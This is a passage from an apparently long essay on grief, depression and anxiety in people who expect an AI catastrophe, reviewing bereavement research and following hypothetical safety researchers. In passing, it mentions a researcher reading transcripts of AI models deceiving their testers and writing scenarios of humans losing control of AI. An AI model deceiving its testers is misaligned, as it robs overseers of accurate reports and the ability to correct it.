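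Anxiety differs from grief and depression because it concerns a threat that might still be averted. An anxious person looks out for danger, plans against it and seeks reassurance, none of which would help with a loss that has already happened. According to Columbia University, the core features of grief are longing for a loved one and preoccupation with them, while those of depression are sadness and loss of interest or pleasure. So it may help to ask people what they want when they feel worst. A mourner will probably want back what she has lost, an anxious person will probably want a promise that the feared event won't happen, and a severely depressed person may not want anything.

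### How well the contrasts hold up

Periyakoil and Hallenbeck acknowledged that evidence for separating grief from depression was lacking. Teaching materials have repeated the contrasts anyway. A table from the University of Arizona (2023), for example, distinguishes grief, which "waxes and wanes," from the "consistent sadness" of depression.

A small study gave little support to the claim that grief fades with time. Falzarano, Prigerson and Maciejewski (2021), in *The Role of Advance Care Planning in Cancer Patient and Caregiver Grief*, interviewed 98 American patients with advanced cancer and their caregivers twice, about ten weeks apart. They asked how often participants longed for the patient to be healthy, felt stunned by the illness and felt numb. On a five-point scale, the caregivers' average score fell by 0.32 points, but the patients' fell by only 0.03.

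Grief that doesn't fade is therefore weak evidence of depression in a dying patient. The same may be true of people who expect an AI catastrophe, since their loss is also still ahead of them. The study could not test whether grief comes in waves, because two interviews would miss whatever happened between them. Researchers would have to question people several times a day to find out.

Most of the data on how far patients' grief overlaps with depression and anxiety come from Greece. Researchers there used the Preparatory Grief in Advanced Cancer Patients scale, on which patients rate 31 items from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 124. *Assessing Grief in Cancer Care* (Mattson, Henderson and Singh Carlson, 2025) reviews several studies that compared these scores with a standard hospital questionnaire on anxiety and depression, including three by Mystakidou and colleagues and one by Kostopoulou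 and colleagues.

| Study | Correlation of grief with anxiety | Correlation of grief with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Mystakidou and colleagues, 2006 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Mystakidou and colleagues, 2008 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Mystakidou and colleagues, 2011 | 0.53 | no figure in the review |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2018 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

In the 2006 Greek study, grief and anxiety scores correlated at 0.82, which means they shared about two thirds of their variation. The true overlap was probably greater, because random error in questionnaires weakens correlations. The study reported reliabilities of about 0.84 for the grief scale and 0.89 for the anxiety questions, where 1 would mean no random error. Two scales with those reliabilities would correlate at only about 0.86 (the square root of 0.84 × 0.89) even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing 0.82 by 0.86 gives a corrected correlation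 of 0.95, so the grief scale hardly distinguished grief from anxiety in that sample. The overlap varies a good deal, though, since the same rough correction gives only 0.61 for the 2011 study.

Mystakidou's team also tested the grief scale as a screening tool. In a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with clinical anxiety and one without, the anxious patient will have the higher grief score about 97% of the time. For depression, the figure is 87%. A score of 40 or more is therefore a good sign that a patient is in distress, but it doesn't reliably show what kind of distress.

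These results don't show that grief is the same as anxiety or depression, since different things can be correlated, as height and weight are. A worsening cancer could make a patient grieve and worry more, and either feeling could bring on the other. Some of the overlap may also come from similar questions, since the grief scale covers sadness, on which a depressed patient will also score high.

Even strong correlations leave many exceptions. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.66 means that about 27 per cent of patients with above-average grief have below-average depression. At 0.49, the figure is about 34 per cent. The woman who enjoyed her apple pie may have had this combination of high grief and low depression.

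Different courses or different responses to treatment would be better evidence that two conditions are separate. The Danish and German studies of relatives provide a little of this evidence, because early grief predicted later problems that initial depression or anxiety did not fully explain.

Mattson and colleagues warn that several of Mystakidou's studies may include the same patients, so the Greek figures are also weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. All the patients had cancer and most were seriously ill, so the overlap between anticipatory grief and depression or anxiety could be larger or smaller in healthy people who expect an AI catastrophe.

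There is much less data on people who fear AI. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used software to label the emotions in posts from two Reddit forums about harm from AI. Fear was prominent in a group of posts about autonomy and control, most of which concerned existential risk and related dangers. Sadness was strongest in posts about dependence on chatbots. This suggests people who write about AI risk are more often afraid than sad, but the software had no label for grief, and frightened people may be more likely to post than grieving people.

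### When worry about AI is excessive

The DSM describes worry as excessive when it is out of proportion to how likely or serious the feared event actually is. A psychiatrist can usually judge this when a man with a secure job fears every evening that he is about to lose it. Experts disagree so widely about the risk from AI that a psychiatrist who believes the lowest estimates will find almost any amount of worry excessive, while one who believes the highest may struggle to say how much is too much.

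A psychiatrist who assumes that the patient is wrong about the risk from AI may diagnose a disorder where there is only a disagreement. Accepting the patient's estimate doesn't solve the problem either, because anxiety may lead people to overestimate danger.

It seems better to look at the worry's effects, since people can have an anxiety disorder about a real danger. The mother of a boy with a severe peanut allergy has good reason to read food labels. But if she reads the same label thirty times and is no calmer, she needs help with her anxiety, and her doctor can see that without playing down the allergy. Similarly, a researcher might worry for an hour about a safety test, decide to repeat it and go home. Her colleague might reread the same forecasts until three in the morning, learn nothing new and be too tired the next day to do the work that could reduce the risk.

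Constant worry can make people worse at dealing with a danger. A surgeon who lies awake every night thinking about patients who might die will probably operate worse in the morning. Some people would object that nobody should be calm in an emergency, so being unable to stop thinking about extinction may be the right response to it. That would be a good reason for constant worry only if the worry helped. Looking at the effects of worry can identify worry that harms the person without making anyone safer, but it can't show how much worry the danger deserves.

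Diagnosing adjustment disorder can involve a similar judgement, because one criterion is distress out of proportion to the stressor. But a clinician can also make the diagnosis when someone has serious trouble functioning, without needing an opinion about AI.

### Hopelessness as a forecast

McGlinchey and colleagues found in 2006 that hopelessness distinguished depressed people from others better than more than half of the DSM's symptoms of depression did. But Carla, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent, will sound hopeless about the world whatever her mood. She may be making a forecast, as an oncologist does when saying that a patient won't recover.

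Dying patients are often right that no cure will come, and Periyakoil and Hallenbeck do not treat that belief as a symptom. They look for hopelessness about everything. A doctor could ask Carla about things her forecast of extinction in ten years doesn't affect, such as whether she is looking forward to dinner on Saturday or thinks this month's experiment might work.

The comparison with dying patients is limited because extinction rules out more hopes than one person's death does. A dying mother can hope that her daughter will have a happy life, but Carla expects her daughter to die too. Hopelessness about the distant future is therefore weaker evidence of depression in Carla than in the dying mother.

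Depression could also make a researcher think catastrophe is more likely. Depressed people tend to expect bad outcomes, so her estimate might rise from 30 to 90 per cent without any new evidence. It would help to know whether her pessimism began before her low mood, whether it extends to matters unrelated to AI, and whether she can say what changed her mind. None of these clues is conclusive, since alarming news could both raise her estimate and lower her mood. Greenberg's survey for 80,000 Hours counted hopelessness and depression together, so its results don't separate respondents who were depressed from those who only had a bleak view of the future.

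Guilt is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Excessive guilt is a symptom of depression, but an engineer at an AI company who feels guilty about helping to cause a catastrophe may be right to feel that way. Freud's contrast helps distinguish the two. If the engineer feels guilty only about his job, he may simply disapprove of what he is doing. He is more likely to be depressed if he also feels worthless as a husband and a friend.

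### Dan, Esther and Felix

Dan, Esther and Felix are hypothetical AI safety researchers in their thirties. Each thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, has been sleeping badly, and has cried at work.

Dan's sadness comes in waves. The last one came when his six-year-old son asked whether he could be a vet when he grew up. Dan longs for the future he used to picture with his son and can say exactly what was in it, from driving lessons to grandchildren. Between the waves he enjoys cooking, plays football on Sundays and does good work. He thinks he is a decent father, and he feels better after talking to a friend. Periyakoil and Hallenbeck would recognise this as grief. They recommend support for grief and think medication should be the exception.

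Esther has felt flat nearly every day for six weeks. She sleeps poorly, has given up climbing, which she used to love, and has lost weight because food no longer appeals to her. She says that she is a fraud and that her team would be better off without her. She blames all of this on AI, but she also feels flat about things unrelated to it. Low mood, loss of pleasure, weight loss, poor sleep and feelings of worthlessness are five symptoms of major depression, so she probably has it, even if she is right about AI. Her remark about her team is also a reason to ask her directly whether she is thinking of suicide.

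Felix is more tense than sad. He checks forecasting websites forty times a day and asks colleagues whether the latest model is the dangerous one. Their answers calm him for about ten minutes. He also worries about his heart, his mortgage and his parents, and he has been like this for most of the year. He enjoys a film when it distracts him, and he cries mainly because he is exhausted. The most likely diagnosis is generalised anxiety disorder. If he felt he had to read every forecast three times to stop something terrible from happening, a clinician would also consider obsessive-compulsive disorder, which needs different treatment.

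Good news would probably affect them differently. Suppose a safety team made a surprising advance and all three halved their estimates of the risk. Dan might be overjoyed and start a savings account for his son. Felix might relax until the evening and then begin looking for mistakes in the paper. Esther might understand the result and feel no better.

Real people are rarely this easy to tell apart. Dan could become depressed while still grieving, and a doctor who met him only once, in a bad week, could mistake his condition for Esther's. The doctor would learn more from a second appointment two weeks later than from another questionnaire, because it would show whether his mood lifts.

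Some problems need clinical care whatever their cause. Anyone who has suicidal thoughts should get professional help promptly, and anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services or a crisis line. People also need care if for weeks they can't work, eat properly, or look after themselves or their children. Time off may help, and some staff at the UK's AI Security Institute have taken it, but it doesn't replace clinical care.

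Clinicians can treat Esther without first settling whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Periyakoil and Hallenbeck urge doctors to treat depression readily even in patients who are close to death, because depression causes so much suffering in the time they have left. Treatment could improve Esther's remaining years, whether she has ten or fifty.

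## Stages, tasks and acceptance in mourning

Dan, the researcher who grieves over AI but still enjoys his football, may wonder what comes next. The evidence is poor for the popular idea that grief has five stages, ending in acceptance. Accepting a catastrophe that hasn't happened could also mean several things, including giving up.

### The five stages

The Swiss-American psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed the stages in her 1969 book *On Death and Dying*, after interviewing terminally ill patients in Chicago. In her account, a patient first denies the diagnosis, perhaps by insisting that the laboratory mixed up the samples. He then gets angry with his doctors, his family or God. Next he bargains, for example by promising to live better if he can see his daughter's wedding. After that he becomes depressed, and finally accepts that he will die.

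The book also applied the stages to patients' families, but Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021) note in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* that Kübler-Ross did not focus on bereavement until a 2005 book with a co-author. By then she was warning that not everyone goes through all the stages or in the same order.

The common objection that interviews with dying people can't show how bereaved people grieve matters less for an AI catastrophe, because people who expect one also expect to die and have their loss ahead of them. But researchers have not established the sequence of stages in dying patients either. *Pathways to Acceptance in Participants of Advanced Cancer Online Support Groups* calls for studies that follow patients over time to find out whether they go through it. In Zagreb, Bilić and colleagues found some spouses in denial, some depressed and some slowly accepting that they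 would be widowed. These spouses might have been at different stages of one process, or they might simply have reacted differently.

The best-known test is the Yale Bereavement Study, which Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues reported in *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* (2007). They interviewed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut during the two years after a death and rated their disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. This list differs slightly from Kübler-Ross's sequence because it includes yearning instead of bargaining.

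Acceptance was the most common response throughout, even in the first months, and yearning was always the most common painful one. Neither finding fits a theory in which people start with denial and reach acceptance last. But the responses did peak in the order the team had expected. Disbelief was highest one month after the death, yearning at four months, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept rising.

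The order appeared only after the team rescaled the scores to compare when each feeling peaked. Suppose yearning falls from 80 to 60 and disbelief from 20 to 10. After rescaling, both fall from the top of the scale to the bottom, which hides that yearning was much stronger throughout.

The order in which the averages peak also need not match the order in which any one person feels things. One widow might feel only disbelief, in the first month, a second only anger, in the fifth, and a third only depression, in the sixth. Their averages would peak in the predicted order, although none of them had gone through more than one stage.

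*Good Grief* (2007), a commentary posted on the palliative care blog Pallimed, reports that 84 per cent of the Yale study's participants were widowed, 97 per cent were white, and the first interview took place an average of 6.3 months after the death. Someone first interviewed at that point had already passed the peaks of all four painful feelings. Members of the Yale team later suggested that "states" might be a better word than "stages".

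*An examination of stage theory of grief* (2010) looked for the same pattern in 614 bereaved young adults, 173 of whom had lost someone to a violent death. It found limited support for the stages. Distress also rose again as the second anniversary of the death approached, which would not be expected if people moved steadily towards acceptance.

Much of the public still believes that grief moves through predictable stages from denial to acceptance. In a survey cited by Avis and colleagues, 30 per cent of the general public thought this definitely true and another 38 per cent thought it probably true. *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* (Venuleo, Rollo and Nogueira, 2026) reports an Italian survey in which nearly 95 per cent of the 233 respondents believed it.

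This belief can do harm. A widow who never feels angry may think she is grieving wrongly, and her friends may decide that she is in denial. For that reason, *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals* (2017) urges everyone, including bereaved people, to discard stage theory. *Grief and grief support needs in Canada* calls stage models "thoroughly debunked". That is fair if "stage models" means a fixed sequence that everyone follows, but denial, anger and sadness are still common reactions to a loss.

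### Applying the stages to AI

The habit of telling people which stage of grief they have reached has spread to arguments about AI. *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, by Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, classifies Western reactions to AI by stage. Bratton thinks AI is a blow to human self-regard, like the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. He is therefore writing mainly about losing the belief that human intelligence is unique, although he also covers people who expect extinction.

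| Stage | Position that Bratton places there | Question the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | AI is hype, or not really intelligent | What can AI do? |
| Anger | AI is a threat that people must resist | Are the harms real, and would resistance reduce them? |
| Bargaining | Law, ethics and alignment can keep AI under control | Can they? |
| Depression | It may already be too late to prevent catastrophe | How likely is catastrophe? |
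| Acceptance | Machine intelligence was bound to emerge | What can people still choose? |

Bratton says the stages have no order and that his scheme is "mere typology" rather than a psychological diagnosis. He finds some truth in every position, but also "neurosis and self-deception" in each, which comes close to a diagnosis.

Bargaining is the most misleading of the labels. When Kübler-Ross's patient promises God that he will be a better man, his promise cannot affect his tumour. A patient with a treatable cancer who agrees to chemotherapy isn't bargaining in this sense, because chemotherapy may work. Alignment research is like the promise to God only if it has no chance of success, and Bratton would have to show that first. As a reason for doubt, he argues that governments could write treaties about nuclear weapons because they understood what the weapons did, whereas nobody yet knows what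 AI is or what its effects will be. That argument deserves an answer, but calling alignment researchers grief-stricken doesn't strengthen it.

Bratton closes by saying that he does not feel grief and that advanced AI does not suggest human extinction. Someone who fears extinction could in turn call this denial, but neither of them would learn anything about AI from such labels.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dying with Whimsy* asked whether the reactions it described were "just the classic stages of grief", and counted attempts to fight back or find a way out as anger and bargaining. On that reading, someone who campaigns for a pause in AI development is partway through grieving and will stop campaigning once they have finished.

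The commenter acknowledged the difficulty, and added that if people can still stop those responsible, failing to try would be cowardly and lazy rather than wise. Another reader replied that people may skip stages or go through them out of order, and that they can live whimsically and still work to save the world.

The post itself had recommended both. Its author thought the chance of catastrophe was about even and described three phases of the urge to do something. People first come up with their own ideas, then lose hope when they find that others are already trying most of them, and finally return to work when they see that there is still something useful for them to do. Nobody has tested this sequence either.

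### Three things people call acceptance

The argument about whether acceptance means giving up is confusing partly because people use the word in three ways:

- **Believing that the loss is likely.** Carla accepts an AI catastrophe in this sense because she puts the chance at 95 per cent.
- **Allowing the feelings it causes.** She might let herself cry after putting her daughter to bed, instead of opening her laptop to avoid it.
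- **Ceasing to resist the loss.** She might leave her job in AI safety because she no longer wants to fight.

People can do any one of these without the others. Carla might be sure of her forecast and work hard on prevention, but never let herself feel anything about it. Anna, who puts the risk at 5 per cent, might cry freely and campaign every weekend. A man who has barely thought about the risk may have stopped resisting because he assumes nothing he does will matter.

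The difference is easy to miss in bereavement research because, as Wortman and Boerner point out in *Beyond the Myths of Coping with Loss*, nothing survivors do can alter a bereavement. A widow who stops fighting her husband's death gives up no chance of saving him, so the Yale team could measure acceptance without asking whether people had stopped resisting. Rising acceptance among the bereaved is therefore no reason to think that an AI safety researcher would be wise to stop trying to prevent a catastrophe.

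Dying patients are a closer comparison, and they can believe a prognosis without being at peace with it. In American research on advanced cancer, patients who understood that their illness was terminal had more difficulty accepting it emotionally than patients who did not understand this. Those who were at peace with the prognosis felt less terrified and better supported, though the support may be why they were at peace.

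A dying patient may also have good reasons to stop resisting. If another round of chemotherapy would probably bring three weeks of nausea and no extra time, he can refuse it and spend those weeks at home. A researcher who stops working on AI safety may gain some peace too, but any resulting increase in risk, however small, falls on everyone.

### Worden's tasks of mourning

The American psychologist William Worden described mourning as a set of tasks in a 1982 handbook for grief counsellors, which he has revised several times since. In a recent version, the tasks are to:

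1. accept the reality of the loss;
2. process the pain of grief;
3. adjust to a world without the dead person;
4. find a lasting connection with the dead person while getting on with a new life.

Wortman and Boerner see one weakness of stage models as making mourners passive. Task models avoid this by giving mourners something to work on instead of a stage to wait for. Venuleo and colleagues note that critics have found task models too schematic as well, since not all mourners take up the tasks in the suggested order.

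Worden wrote his four tasks of mourning for people who had already lost someone. People who expect an AI catastrophe can work on all four in much the usual way for losses they have already suffered, such as an abandoned career. It is less clear what the tasks would involve when the loss is the catastrophe itself.

**Accepting the reality of the loss.** Nobody can literally do this before the loss happens, so the nearest equivalent is to accept the danger. Ben would admit that, by his own estimate, his daughter has an even chance of dying young, and he would stop telling himself that someone else will solve the problem. He could still work on prevention, and accepting the danger would probably help, since people seldom work hard against a danger they won't admit. But if he told himself that her death was certain, he would be going beyond his evidence and giving up his reason to act.

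Ben can start processing the pain now by talking to a friend, crying, or writing down what he is afraid of losing, and none of this commits him to giving up. He probably can't finish, though. The Danish caregivers who grieved most before a death did not grieve less afterwards, and the next alarming announcement may hurt Ben as much as the last. He also need not worry if he has little pain to process, because Wortman and Boerner found little support for the common assumption that mourners must work through their feelings to recover.

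**Adjusting to a world without the person.** A widower may have to learn to cook, to think of himself as single, and to make sense of a world in which his wife could die at 40. Extinction would leave no such world to adjust to. Trying to adjust early could also do harm, as it did to the marriage of the soldier's wife Lindemann described. Ben's daughter is alive and needs a father who hasn't got used to being without her. This task comes closest to giving up, because a researcher who had fully adjusted to extinction would have stopped trying to prevent it.

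Ben can still adjust to living with the risk, for example by working fewer weekends. If AI took control permanently but left people alive, the survivors would face Worden's task roughly as he described it.

**Finding a lasting connection.** A mother whose son has died may keep his photograph on the piano and still make new friends. Nobody could do this for humanity after extinction, but people can do something like it for hopes they have already given up. Bloom could still love the idea of living for thousands of years without planning for it.

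In 1982 Worden described this task as withdrawing emotional energy from the dead person and investing it in another relationship. For a parent who expects to lose a child, that would mean loving the child less in order to suffer less, which few parents would want to do even if they could. In his later versions of the task, mourners could stay attached to the person who died.

### Neimeyer and making sense of a loss

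Robert Neimeyer, an American psychologist, puts meaning at the centre of mourning. As Wortman and Boerner describe his theory, a major loss disrupts a person's sense of who they are and the story they tell about their life. Mourners have to reorganise that story so that their past and future fit together again. For example, a father whose only child dies may have to work out whether he is still a father.

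The 2010 study of young adults gives the theory some support. How much sense people had made of a death predicted their grief much better than how long ago it had happened. Neimeyer co-wrote the study, and the result favours his own theory. People who are less distressed may find it easier to make sense of a death, in which case the sense-making would be a result of recovery.

The theory may also apply to losses other than a death. *From ADHD Diagnosis to Meaning*, for instance, asks whether grief theory can help explain how people rebuild their life stories after a diagnosis of ADHD. The theory applies fairly easily to Bloom. His belief in a soul, and later his hope of defeating ageing, gave his life story the same happy ending, and he has now lost that ending twice.

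Bloom can start rewriting the story before any catastrophe, and the new version doesn't have to involve surrender. The story "I was one of the people who tried to stop it" makes prevention more important. But a widow can work out what her marriage meant because it is over, while Bloom doesn't yet know how his story ends. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe needs a story that would still make sense if humanity survived, which is harder to write if they put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent than if they put it at 50.

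### Deliberate grieving

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, proposed a more practical method in *Deliberate Grieving* (2022), the first post in a planned series about grieving for a world that may be doomed. He describes grieving as coming to terms with the fact that something important no longer exists, can't exist at the moment, or never existed. He treats it as a skill that people can practise on small losses.

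His clearest example comes from the pandemic. Arnold had fallen out with members of his quarantine bubble over Covid rules, and months later he was still waking up in tears about once a week. His method has five steps:

1. He needs to grieve but hasn't noticed. He only feels annoyed, frustrated, afraid or defensive.
2. He notices that he feels this way because he is clinging to something, and begins to suspect that it no longer makes sense.
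3. He tells himself that it is time to grieve, often reluctantly.
4. He works out exactly what he is clinging to and compares it with how things are. In the quarantine dispute, he realised that he wanted respected elders of his community to interview everyone and decide who had been at fault. That was never going to happen.
5. Once he sees this clearly, he lets the wish go. In this case he cried and felt a weight lift.

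Most of the work is in the fourth step, which can take months or years. It can also end when he discovers that the thing is real and worth keeping, so he keeps it.

Arnold thinks grieving improves people's judgement because they plan badly when they count on things that aren't there. It also makes them easier to work with. If he clings to his own design for a web page, his colleagues have to spend an afternoon arguing with him, and the better design may not justify the time. If an AI safety researcher can grieve for a method that doesn't work after spending three years on it, she can admit that it has failed and try something else, and her team no longer has to humour her.

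Arnold grieves personal losses rather than the survival of humanity. His 2024 list, *Things I've Grieved*, includes particular relationships, his hopes for a community in Berkeley, and a free weekend that he gave up to fly to a conference. It also includes the idea of living in a small, cute village and ignoring the existential risk that threatens it. He gave up that idea because of the risk, so here grieving left him free to work on prevention.

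Arnold prefers "grieving" to "letting go" for a related reason. He quotes Logan Strohl, who thinks people easily confuse letting go with giving up, whereas someone who grieves stays aware of how much the lost thing was worth.

The evidence for this is mostly Arnold's own experience. Four or five people thanked him privately for the post, but he later said that its tone had oversold the method, because major losses still took him a long time to grieve. Rituals seemed to help him more. One winter he and a few friends sat by a fire for an hour, mostly in silence, and afterward about a third of his heavy melancholy about community and existential risk was gone. A second such evening a year later got him most of the way to feeling whole.

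The method also works best when the facts are settled. Arnold could find out that no elders were coming to judge his dispute, but Ben has no way to know whether his daughter will grow up. Arnold admits that it is often unclear when to grieve and when to fight. Well after publishing the post, he still wanted to write the follow-up Ben would need, on "Pre Grieving in the face of uncertainty".

### Accepting without grieving

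One LessWrong commenter, replying to an essay that advised frightened readers to grieve on purpose, called grief largely "an avoidable problem" that people bring on themselves by failing to accept things fully. The commenter argued that with enough practice beforehand, acceptance takes a single step, which is saying that all is well and carrying on. The commenter also warned against accepting so much that one stops acting, and would still try to stop a catastrophe if given the chance.

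A reader of Arnold's post similarly suggested that much of grieving is a performance, and that people can sometimes replace it with ruthlessness, by deciding what matters most and sacrificing the rest without drama.

Bereavement research supports part of this. Wortman and Boerner call it a myth that every mourner will show great distress, and some people have relatively little after a death. Many of the Danish caregivers also had little grief at any point. So Ben could take the danger seriously and feel little grief without being in denial.

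The Danish caregivers with little grief may have had calmer temperaments, more distant relationships or easier deaths to witness. Nobody showed that practising acceptance had reduced their grief, so their example doesn't establish that people can choose to grieve less. The commenter who recommended acceptance did not believe that doom was inevitable, and so could say that all is well more easily than Carla, who does believe it.

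### What each approach predicts

These approaches lead to different expectations about who will cope well with an expected AI catastrophe.

| Approach | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Five stages | Distress changes in a set order and ends in calm, so people who have believed in the danger for longest should be the most accepting |
| Worden's tasks | People who admit the danger and face the pain cope better than people who avoid both, but nobody can complete the tasks while the loss is still ahead |
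| Neimeyer's meaning reconstruction | People who can fit the danger into their life story cope better, however long they have believed in it |
| Arnold's deliberate grieving | People who let go of hopes that are beyond saving make better plans and work better with others |
| Acceptance without grief | People who have practised acceptance stay calm and keep working without a period of mourning |

No study appears to have tested any of these predictions on people who expect an AI catastrophe. The same is true of the dual process model, in which mourners alternate between attending to the loss and getting on with life.

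One fairly simple test would compare the many people who became alarmed about AI in April 2022 with those who became alarmed only after the warnings of September 2026. If the stage theory is right, the first group should now be much calmer. If Neimeyer is right, the date should matter less than whether someone has found a way to make sense of the danger. Researchers would have to ask separately whether people still work on prevention, because someone who is at peace and still working could score as high on an acceptance questionnaire as someone who has given up.

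## Moving between grief and daily work

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, psychologists at Utrecht University, published the dual process model in 1999 as an alternative to theories that divide grief into stages or tasks. They thought a death causes two kinds of stress. A widow, for example, misses her husband, and she also has to do his half of the paperwork, replace his income and get used to going to parties alone.

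Loss-oriented coping means dealing with the loss itself, which includes crying, remembering him, visiting the grave and trying to take in that he is dead. Restoration-oriented coping means dealing with the changes his death brings, which can be just as stressful. In the model she can't do both at once, so she alternates. She might spend an evening crying over photographs and the next morning at the bank, until a song on the radio makes her cry again. While she deals with one set of problems she avoids the other, and this avoidance is useful because it lets her face the loss in amounts she can manage.

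She also needs time away from both, to see friends, watch a film or just rest. Stroebe and Schut (2016, *Overload*) explain that "one cannot cope the whole time" because it is exhausting. They expect trouble at the extremes, such as when a widow does little but grieve for years, or throws herself into work and never lets herself think about the death. A widow whose husband died violently may swing uncontrollably between the two.

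### Tests of the model

Researchers have found good evidence that mourners do both kinds of coping, but they know much less about how mourners alternate between them. In *Toward the Development of an Inventory of Daily Widowed Life (IDWL)*, Caserta and Lund tested a 22-item questionnaire on 163 widowed people aged 45 to 94. Subtracting the loss score from the restoration score gives a measure of balance, with zero meaning equal amounts of each. But a widow who alternates, grieving all weekend and handling practical matters all week, could score zero, and so could one who mixes the two all day without alternating.

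In *An experience sampling study exploring associations between contextual factors and prolonged grief* (Pociūnaitė, Kraiss and colleagues, 2025), 53 bereaved adults rated 11 grief reactions five times a day for two weeks. They were more preoccupied with the loss when they were alone than when they were in pleasant company, avoided it more when they were away from home, and felt lonelier later in the day. Grief therefore seems to vary with circumstances, but company may not be what relieves it, since people may also seek company when they already feel better.

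In 2022, nine bereaved adults in Copenhagen met researchers nine times to compare the model with their own experience. They recognised the alternation but did not feel they could take breaks from grief. They also said that both kinds of coping happened together in the early months. One of them, for example, went out to buy groceries and broke down in the queue. All nine had joined through grief support organisations and were still grieving at least a year after the death, so they may have found breaks harder to take than most bereaved people do.

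The fairest trials compare a dual process treatment with one that deals only with loss, because both groups then get the same attention. *Dual-Process Bereavement Group Intervention (DPBGI) for Widowed Older Adults* (Chow, Caserta and colleagues, 2018) reports such a trial with 125 Chinese widows and widowers. The researchers randomly assigned 12 community centres to run one kind of group or the other, each with seven weekly two-hour sessions and an outing. Grief and depression fell in both, but further in the groups that also covered restoration. Anxiety and loneliness fell only in those groups.

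An earlier American trial, Living After Loss, made a similar comparison with 328 widowed people over 50 and found no clear difference. In the dual process groups, half of the 14 sessions dealt with loss and half with practical matters, in a fixed order regardless of what each person needed that week. Its organisers later concluded that such a course changes how people cope only if it is long enough and suits people who are stuck on either loss or practical matters. The case for adding restoration is promising but unsettled, because one trial had only 12 centres and the other found no clear difference.

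Other trials provide less evidence about the model itself. Newsom, Schut and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of bereavement counselling through a community‐based organization*, followed 344 bereaved people in Scotland, of whom 156 had counselling based partly on the model. The other 188 wanted it but mostly could not find a suitable time or get to the sessions. After 12 months, grief had fallen about equally in both groups. After 18 months, the counselled group was doing better by a third of a standard deviation, meaning its average member was doing better than about 63 per cent of the other group. The groups may have differed from the start, and any decent counselling might have had the same effect.

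*Application of the dual process model in end-of-life and bereavement interventions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 studies of support based on the model, ten of them randomised. The most impressive result among these treatments is from Katherine Shear's therapy for complicated grief. In a 2014 trial with 151 people aged 50 or over, about 71 per cent of those who received it improved substantially, compared with 32 per cent of those who received another established therapy. But patients in Shear's therapy also retell the story of the death and revisit places they avoid, so its success is not clear evidence for alternation.

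According to Wu and colleagues, there is no standard way to measure how people switch between the two kinds of coping. Few of the studies began before the death, and one that did involved a ten-week group for 25 relatives of people dying with dementia. The model's central idea therefore remains poorly tested even among widows, and there is even less evidence about people grieving over an expected loss.

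### Whether safety work counts as facing the loss

For a bereaved person, work usually belongs on the restoration side. *How Do Drug-Death-Bereaved Parents Adjust to Life Without the Deceased?*, for example, treats going back to work as restoration. Mourners can also get a few hours at the office in which nobody mentions the dead person.

A widow may go to the office to get away from what she grieves over. Dan, the AI safety researcher whose grief comes in waves, has to go home for that, because his job is to find out whether new models will deceive the people testing them.

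The model doesn't obviously account for trying to prevent a loss, since it describes people such as widows, whose loss has already happened. Relatives of dying patients are a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues count nursing tasks as restoration, even though a daughter who changes her mother's morphine patch is reminded each time that her mother is dying. By that reasoning, Dan's job is also restoration, even though he took it because of the danger, since it brings its own deadlines and responsibilities.

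It seems more useful to classify what he is doing at a given moment than the job itself. He is focused on the task when he hunts for a bug, but he is facing the loss when he pictures his son at twenty while reading a transcript in which a model lies. When he has to describe how a catastrophe might unfold, he does both, much as the mourners in Copenhagen said they did in the early months.

A researcher can also avoid grieving while thinking about AI for 70 hours a week. He may know the arguments about the risk well but never let himself think about his son. Stroebe and Schut would see a resemblance to the widow who plunges into work. His colleagues might never notice that he is avoiding grief, because he appears to face the danger all day.

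If Dan never gets away, the model predicts exhaustion. In their 2016 paper, Stroebe and Schut admitted they had neglected "overload", the feeling of having more to deal with than one can manage. They now think switching between sources of stress may make little difference to someone in this state. A demanding job that a person could normally handle may become too much during grief. They suggest overload could lead to burnout, with chronic fatigue, cynicism and a sense that nothing matters.

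That prediction fits the burnout therapists described to Rodriguez, but Stroebe and Schut proposed it as a research question and had not tested it. The remedy is for the overloaded person to reduce the load, partly by telling others frankly what would help, and this is at least easy to try. Dan, for example, might ask a colleague to take the worst transcripts for two weeks.

### Dan's week

The table follows Dan through an ordinary week, leaving out sleep, travel and chores.

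| When | What Dan does | Hours | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, day | Repairs the software that runs a safety test | 8 | Restoration |
| Monday, evening | Cooks with his son | 1.5 | Time off |
| Tuesday, day | Reads transcripts of a model deceiving its testers, and keeps thinking of his son | 8 | Both |
| Wednesday, day | Writes a scenario of how people might lose control of AI | 8 | Both |
| Wednesday, night | Reads forecasts alone in bed | 2 | Loss |
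| Thursday, day | Plans the team's budget | 8 | Restoration |
| Thursday, evening | Talks with his wife about whether to have a second child | 1 | Both |
| Friday, day | Writes up the test results | 8 | Restoration |
| Friday, evening | Has drinks with colleagues, who discuss how long humanity has left | 3 | Loss |
| Saturday, morning | Answers work messages at his son's swimming lesson | 1 | Restoration |
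| Saturday, evening | Watches a film with his wife | 2 | Time off |
| Sunday, morning | Plays football | 2 | Time off |
| Sunday, evening | Writes about the future he used to picture, and cries | 0.5 | Loss |

Dan spends 25 of these 53 hours on restoration, 5.5 on the loss, 17 on both and 5.5 on neither. He has the loss in mind for 22.5 hours, though he sits down to grieve for only half an hour. Some of these classifications are debatable. On Wednesday night he may be worrying rather than grieving, and on a good Tuesday the transcripts might be just an absorbing technical puzzle.

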